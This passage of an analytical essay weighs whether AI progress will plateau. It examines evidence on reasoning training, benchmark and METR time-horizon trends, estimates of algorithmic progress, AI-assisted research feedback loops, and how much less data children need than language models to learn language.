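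OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools) a day in October 2026, at list prices, and that the top tenth used at least $23,000. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep these agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These researchers work for the company that sells the agents and don't pay for them, so their answers are weak evidence that the agents are worth the price elsewhere.

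### New abilities or more reliable ones

In 2025, Yue and colleagues started a dispute over what reasoning training does. They found that trained models beat the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models often solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that the training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, without adding new abilities.

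A hypothetical example shows how reasoning training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem but lower its score with many. Before training, the model solves each of 100 problems in 10% of attempts. Afterwards, it solves 60 of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. Its score with one attempt rises from 10% to 54%, while its score with 1,024 attempts, where one success per problem is enough, falls from almost 100% to 60%.

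*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen and Gemma models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. Training usually raised the one-attempt score and lowered the 1,024-attempt score, especially in mathematics, as Yue's team had found. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, whether the score rose or fell depended on whether the training data included 5,000 coding problems.

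Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training in mathematics. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the original model's attempts compared every pair of items directly, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that the strategy was new, since the original model might have used it if given more attempts. Their theory can't show whether it was new either, because it assumes a fixed library of strategies.

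The distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones more reliably matters less to the plateau argument than it seems to. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the proof once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the proof 12% of the time. The model could already produce each step, but for someone who needs the proof, it has gained a new ability.

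A more serious question is whether the gains spread to other subjects. After Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same mathematics problems, one got better where the other got worse on many tasks outside mathematics and code. So Marcus had good reason to doubt that success in mathematics would carry over automatically.

### Benchmark results

Models have improved enormously on problems with checkable answers. One example is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores are for slightly different tests, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. An error in the answer key can make a correct solution count as wrong, so the correction may explain some of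 the rise. It can't explain most of the rise if Tier 4 had the same share of errors, because a model that failed every faulty problem could still have scored about 58% by solving the rest.

On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best score in the plainer setup rose from below 1% to Astra's 62.7% in six months. Astra scored 99.9% in the setup that kept its private reasoning, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, which also reports an objection that rival developers can't use that setup. The lower score is therefore the fair way to compare developers or measure progress since March, and it is still a huge improvement.

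The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so a single faulty test has less influence on it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Neither figure is evidence of a slowdown, although an index built from benchmarks shares their bias towards questions with clear answers.

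A mathematical proof may soon provide better evidence of what AI models can do than test scores. The blogger TheZvi wrote in *AI #196* in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Claude has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians agree that the formal statement matches the original problem, the result could not be explained by Claude having seen the answer in training.

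TheZvi also reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-trained models has improved over time. The improvement suggests that pre-training has not stopped working altogether, but it is compatible with Sutskever's remark if the returns had become disappointing for their cost.

### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete, where length is the time the task takes a person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

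Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out 60%. Even a 60% cut would undo only about six months of growth.

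In November 2026, METR released results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer than earlier ones. The full title of the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

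A general stall by 2026 therefore did not happen. Marcus replies that his 2022 essay was about pure scaling, and that recent gains probably owe a lot to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verifiers. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* counts this as a vindication of hybrid systems. His 2022 essay already classed the Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, so he isn't changing his definition after the fact. But under a definition that broad, the products he expected to disappoint in 2025 are also hybrids, and they kept improving.

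His stronger objection is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon on METR's older set of tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the horizon would be under 4 minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. Users who can't check a model's work would care most about the 95% and 99% horizons, which METR's tasks are poorly suited to measuring.

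Reliability has improved, though. One person who replied to tdo thought that 25 minutes counted strongly against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. The scenario's steepest curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours as the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from early 2026, so on this measure the scenario was only a few months too early.

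### Results on real work

Success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are all scored automatically, involve no interaction with other agents, and rarely have a penalty for mistakes. He also argues that METR tested too few people and drew too heavily on its own network. If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, the rate of growth would not change. The problem is more serious if real work is difficult in ways that the tasks leave out.

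The upper half of this table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. The lower half gives the time horizons those estimates imply on a curve like METR's, if the two groups of tasks typically take three and six hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
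| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough because each curve has only two points, and they are especially rough at 80%, which requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks. Still, the horizon more than doubled in seven months at 50% success but hardly moved at 80%, which suggests why people draw opposite conclusions from the same company's data.

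Naam concentrates on the 80% level, where he puts the horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, or between 6 and 9 hours. He concludes that popular forecasts badly overstate what AI can do and that the gap is growing.

A likely explanation is that agents fail at some tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. If 15% of tasks are impossible for an agent however short they are, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's figures range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The 25% figure is surprising because code is supposed to be easy to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that work that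 looks finished can contain mistakes people have to correct, so passing the tests may not be enough. Researchers may also be giving better agents harder work, in which case the success rates understate the improvement.

Naam is right that a horizon of many hours on a benchmark doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's work for that long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two had the highest ECI scores. But Naam's evidence is about the level of performance and the pace of improvement, and it doesn't show a stall, since OpenAI's agents completed a larger share of the longer tasks in October than in March.

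Models are weakest on tasks where nobody can define a good answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that people were better than models at scoring philosophical arguments. TheZvi describes a similar weakness in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, he writes, and most of the user feedback he saw was negative. Marcus's doubt about open-ended work has therefore held up better than his doubt about reasoning training as a whole.

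Physical work is even further from what these tests cover, because every task in them is done on a computer. A model that can finish a week of programming may not be able to fix a leaking pipe. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving cars, but warned that much of its data for domains other than software was less robust.

### How progress could still stall

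Progress may stall later because reasoning training will stop being a small part of the compute budget. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that the horizon will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. A developer starting from DeepSeek's 3.75% can increase reinforcement-learning compute about 27-fold before it equals pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased it more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. Once the two are about equal, reasoning training can grow only about as fast as the total budget. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November suggests that the slowdown had not begun by then.

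AI systems might offset such a slowdown by speeding up research. Naam cites METR's finding that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and its judgement that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Outsiders can't check this properly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam also cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace since 2022 is a poor guide to progress once spending growth has to slow.

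## Whether new techniques can be counted on

The fourth premise of the plateau argument is that no technique within reach changes the first three premises enough to matter. The usual reply is that nobody can rule out an undiscovered technique. That is true, but people use it to support three different claims: that a better technique is possible, that researchers will probably find one, and that they will find it soon.

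### What the brain shows

The human brain is the best evidence that a better technique is possible. It runs on about 20 watts, and people become generally intelligent after hearing and reading far fewer words than a language model trains on. Some physical process can therefore produce general intelligence from modest resources, so the fourth premise is false if it means that no such process exists.

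We can't infer from the brain that engineers will find the process, or when they might. Birds were proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and Leonardo da Vinci was sketching flying machines in the 1480s, but the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903. The sun is proof that fusion can release energy, but after some seventy years of work, no one has built a commercial fusion power plant.

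People can object to any forecast of a limit, in any field, by saying that someone may invent a new technique, even when the forecast turns out to be right. That possibility is a good reason not to be certain of a plateau, but showing that a plateau is unlikely requires evidence about how often useful techniques arrive and how much they help.

### Counting past advances

One way to get such evidence is to count. The calculation below is an illustration and not a forecast. Fourteen years have passed since AlexNet in 2012. If $k$ advances of the needed size arrived in that time, independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is

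$$P=1-e^{-5k/14}$$

| What counts as an advance | $k$ | At least one in five years | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Also reasoning training | 2 | 51% | 16% |
| Also large-scale pre-training and learning from human preferences | 4 | 76% | 42% |
| Also mixtures of experts, diffusion, distillation and the 2022 rebalancing of model size and data | 8 | 94% | 78% |

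The answer depends almost entirely on which advances are on the list. A sceptic could also say that none of them was big enough to count, since none produced general intelligence by the stricter definitions. Then $k$ is zero and the formula gives a probability of zero, which is hard to believe too.

Agreeing on the list wouldn't help much, because two events in 14 years are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The rates reasonably compatible with them give anything from an 8% to a 92% chance of another within five years. The rate may also change over time. Far more people now work on AI, with far more compute, but researchers may already have found the easiest ideas.

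Counting breakthroughs may also be the wrong approach if most progress comes in small steps. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) cite a review by Grace of several older fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small, fairly steady improvements. She warned that these figures were probably optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract more attention.

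### How fast algorithms improve

By Ord's figure for algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. This matches an estimate for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates vary widely, but most are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then separated the effect of compute from everything else:

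$$Q=s\ln C+b$$

Here $Q$ is a model's ability, $C$ is its training compute, $s$ is the ability gained from extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated $s$ from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six.

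That factor is very sensitive to $s$. The less extra compute seems to help, the more of the past improvement the method attributes to algorithms. The factor is 4 with the slope from Llama 2 and 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50.

The highest well-known figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a fixed benchmark score, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a trend line to them. Across many scores, the median reduction in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Individual trend lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two or three models.

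In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a reader suspected that two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. The author removed both and still got 16 and 44, and the reader withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and many use more compute when answering, which the method doesn't count.

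MIRI's figure is also about catching up, which is easier than leading. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). The plateau argument is about the leading models, whose developers have no stronger model to distil.

The last column of this table applies each rate to the toy case from the start, in which general intelligence required a million times more compute than the world could supply.

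| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Years to a millionfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 3-fold | 12.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability of leading models | 6-fold | 7.7 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up | 16-fold | 5.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up | 60-fold | 3.4 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review, found estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Developers keep training compute secret, benchmarks go out of date, and few people outside the companies know how much compute goes into the later stages of training. One common method also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which a critic calculated could overstate the growth rate up to ninefold.

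Much of this progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it should have been about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large, and Epoch AI thinks better data explain much of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments. On the simplest reading of their result, which they call naive, better data engineering accounts for most of the progress in that period. OpenWebText, from 2019, contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but by 2025 developers could train a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

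Improvements of this kind count against the fourth premise as much as a new architecture would, but they may run out sooner, because a developer who has already removed the bad pages gains little by filtering again.

### Whether new designs change the exponent

Under a scaling law, the gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss is $AC^{-\alpha}$, where $C is compute. A technique that lowers only the constant $A$ shrinks the gap by the same factor at every level of compute, but halving the gap again still requires multiplying compute by as much as before. Raising the exponent $\alpha$ reduces that multiple for every later halving, so a technique that does this weakens the plateau argument much more.

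In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured exponents for three designs on the same data. One was an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary.

| Design | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
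| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

(The 2022 scaling law has an exponent of about 0.15, so it needs only about a hundredfold increase. That law came from different text, cut into different tokens, so the differences within the table mean more than the absolute values.)

A new design can therefore change the exponent while the data stay the same, which weakens theories that attribute small exponents to the nature of language alone. But this happened only once in this comparison, and the later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested hardly changed the exponent.

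The transformer's advantage grows with scale because of the higher exponent. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, both of which have benefits that depend on scale. For pre-training, this supports a value of $k$ near 1 or 2.

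The yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer. The apparent yearly progress comes from larger compute budgets, which increase an advantage the transformer always had over the LSTM. If compute stopped growing, that part of algorithmic progress would stop too. Optimists who expect better algorithms to make up for a chip shortage may therefore be counting on gains that require more chips.

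However, the estimate for 2023 extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters. It assumes that the trend holds over several more orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent designs.

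Earlier work shows that results from small models can be a poor guide to which design is better. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Several other designs matched or beat the plain transformer at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones, and the plain transformer improved most steeply with scale. Its prediction score improved by 8.4% from the "base" to the "large" size, compared with 2.7% for the Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation.

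This is a good reason to distrust a new architecture that has beaten transformers only at small sizes. But researchers could also wrongly reject a good architecture because of poor results. The largest mixture-of-experts model in the study did worse than the next largest, but Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled it poorly, and Google later used mixtures of experts in its Gemini models. A small laboratory may also overlook a design that works well only at large sizes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so a shortage of chips could slow discovery as well as training.

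### Whether AI can speed up the search

AI systems might find new techniques faster than people can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several measures, reported by Anthropic and OpenAI, of how much their models help with research. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for 2025 Claude models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

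These figures come from companies that sell the models, and none of the figures measures discoveries. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be running many more experiments or writing much longer programs. OpenAI's figure measures what the company spends on its agents, which at least shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth a lot of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is enough to make progress speed up on its own, without more people or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. But ideas also become harder to find. In their model, algorithmic efficiency can keep growing at the same rate only if research effort grows along with it, so the loop sustains itself if

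$$r\times u\times q>1$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They set it to 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. $u$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $q$ is the number of points gained from each 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains itself if $u$ is above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point increases research effort by more than about 15%.

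Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual value by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms would add about 4.5 points, which at that rate would raise research effort by a little under 50%, less than the doubling the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point.

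The threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues found, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 9%. If efficiency grows tenfold, the threshold drops to 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself if the engineers were right. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since companies began using so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger, which seems the most likely reading, though the data are weak.

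A faster search may still miss the techniques that matter most to the plateau argument. AI agents are well suited to speeding up programs because checking whether a program runs faster takes little compute, but testing a new architecture takes much more. Improving only some parts of the process also has limited value. If two training stages use equal compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues think agents may get much better at such optimisation without finding ways for models to learn efficiently in new environments, though they allow that a narrow system could find one by chance.

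The need for experiments and data could also slow the search for new techniques. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An AI system that did research around the clock would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

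### What researchers expect

In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is limited evidence for a plateau, because a respondent who expected a better approach within a year could have given the same answer. The question also didn't specify whether reasoning training and tools count as current approaches. Most respondents were academics, who have less financial stake in scaling than AI companies do but also less access to unpublished results.

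Several prominent sceptics reject the fourth premise. Marcus and LeCun expect current language models to fall short, but both have an alternative in mind. Ord accepts that algorithms have been improving quickly.

Ilya Sutskever holds a similar position. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research to begin in 2026. He has a commercial interest in ideas mattering more than scale, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, far less than the largest developers spend on chips. His periods also oversimplify the history, since reasoning training, a new technique, arrived during his age of scaling.

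Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that general intelligence may need one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. In the illustration above, needing two breakthroughs instead of one ($k=2$) lowers the chance within five years from 51% to 16%. Hassabis has an interest in the answer, because a small number of missing breakthroughs is a good reason to keep funding a research laboratory.

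Forecasts of dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Such unstable forecasts are little help in predicting when a particular technique will arrive.

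Shorter-range forecasts differ just as much. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even such a system might not triple the pace of progress, because it could still run short of chips, data or good ideas.

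## The data gap between machines and people

People learn from far fewer words than language models do. It is hard to say how much more they learn from each word, because children and language models have different starting points, inputs and eventual abilities. Researchers have begun to measure how much of this gap they can close without replacing the transformer.

### What sample efficiency measures

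Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. To compare two learners, choose a task and a level of performance $q$, and let $n(q)$ be the smallest number of examples with which a learner reaches that level. Learner A is then

$$\frac{n_B(q)}{n_A(q)}$$

times as sample-efficient as learner B. If one student passes a driving test after 20 lessons and another after 40, the first is twice as efficient. The ratio may change with $q$, and it is undefined if one of the learners never reaches the level at all.

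The gap also depends on what each learner already knows. A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters. Further training on a new task (fine-tuning) usually takes far fewer examples because the model builds on what it has already learned. A model can also learn from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. If it is given the meanings of invented words, it can use them immediately, but it loses them when the conversation ends.

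Large language models often learn quite efficiently from a prompt, but only after learning very inefficiently from scratch. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe a competition to train models on small amounts of text. They had hoped to test the models by prompting, but found that 100 million words were too few for models to learn reliably from prompts. They cite earlier research in which the parts of the network needed for this kind of learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A person who picks up a card game in ten minutes also draws on years of experience, so comparing that person with an untrained network would be unfair.

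### Counting the words

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words by college age. The table converts tokens to words at 1.3 tokens per word.

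| Learner | Words | Multiple of a 13-year-old's total |
|---|---|---|
| Person at 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| Person at college age | 350 million | 3.5 |
| Pythia, a family of small research models | 230 billion | 2,300 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 11.5 trillion | 115,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | more than 7.7 trillion | more than 77,000 |

Astra's figure is only the minimum that OpenAI has disclosed. Many models also read some of their text more than once.

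A multiple of 100,000 does not measure sample efficiency, because the learners do not reach the same level. Llama 3 and Astra can write computer programs and answer questions about tax law in several languages, which few 13-year-olds can do. A fair comparison would measure how many words a model needs to match a child at something the child can do. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* adds that people hear words alongside many other clues, while a language model gets only the text.

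### Children learn faster as they go

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, proposes that children need less data partly because they get better at learning. He used records of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, whose parents had reported at least three times which words they said. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word (the chance that the child says it divided by the chance that the child doesn't) grow with age $t$:

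$$\frac{P}{1-P}\propto t^{\kappa}$$

If every hearing of a word counted equally, $\kappa$ would be about 1, and the odds of a child saying the word would double when the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A child with a 0.1% chance of saying a word at 12 months would have a 61% chance at 24 months, compared with 0.2% if $\kappa$ were 1.

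Frank then trained models with GPT-2's architecture on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For these models $\kappa$ was close to 1, which fits the scaling laws. Each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining gap under those laws (about 18% with the 2022 exponent for data), whereas children removed a larger fraction with each doubling.

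A high $\kappa$ might have another cause. If a child starts to say a word only after hearing it a fixed number of times, the odds that the child says it will rise steeply around that number, even though each hearing counts the same. If so, early and late words should take about the same number of hearings, but Frank estimates that the number falls exponentially with the age at which children learn the word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may say "ibex" the day after hearing it at the zoo.

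The study doesn't establish why children's learning speeds up. Their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they also use the language they know to interpret what they hear. A network could in principle use what it knows in the same way, and large models do learn new words from a prompt, but Frank points out that this ability typically appears only after training on vastly more data than a child gets. The order of the material is a less likely cause. Parents mostly do not adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and earlier attempts to train models on simple text before difficult text did not improve them. Frank's evidence comes from fitting curves to parents' reports of what children say, so some of the acceleration may be in saying words rather than in knowing them.

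### Sight, interaction and inheritance

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun has argued in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2{,}000{,}000\approx 1.15\times10^{14}\text{ bytes}$$

Ten trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, come to $4\times10^{13}$ bytes. The four-year-old has therefore received nearly three times as many bytes of data as a model trained on that much text.

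Much of the visual data is redundant, since a child may look at the same wall for minutes at a time. But even if 99.9% of the bytes were redundant, the rest would still be several hundred times the size of a transcript of everything the child had heard. Some redundancy is also useful, because a child has to see the same objects repeatedly to discover that they persist.

A bigger problem for the estimate is that blind children receive almost none of these bytes, yet they learn to speak and reason, and grow up generally intelligent by any ordinary standard. Touch, hearing and movement must be enough, even though they carry much less data than sight. The amount of visual data therefore cannot explain why people need so few words, though vision may well help sighted children learn faster.

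Adding pictures or conversation to a model's training has not helped much so far. In the 2025 competition that Charpentier and colleagues describe, one track allowed images with captions. It drew a single entry, which did worse than the organisers' models. Another track let a small model learn from a larger one's feedback. The winning model wrote story endings, which the larger model graded for coherence, readability and creativity. It scored 54.4 on language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best text-only model. Neither track closely reproduced how a child learns, though. The image models had to use ready-made descriptions of the pictures, which may have limited their performance, and none of the models could act on anything.

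Children also inherit a brain shaped by evolution, so they do not learn from scratch as a randomly initialized network does. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. The genome is too small to hold the facts a person learns by 13, but it can specify a very good procedure for learning them. This suggests the procedure has a fairly short description, though engineers may still take a long time to find it.

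### The BabyLM competitions

BabyLM, the competition behind these results, has run every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in Strict-Small. The standard 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model processes in training, including repeats, to ten times the track's word limit. They did this partly because children don't go through the same text hundreds of times, and partly because repeated training had favoured teams with more computers.

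Wilcox (2025) concludes from the 2023 round that models can learn robust rules of grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet the way a child does. The 2025 round supports this. On BLiMP, a test in which a model must prefer "the keys are on the table" to "the keys is on the table", some entries trained on at most 100 million words did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A transformer therefore does not need trillions of words to learn basic grammar. The small models fell short of both people and Llama on GLUE, a broader set of language-understanding tasks. An award-winning paper also found the small models well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

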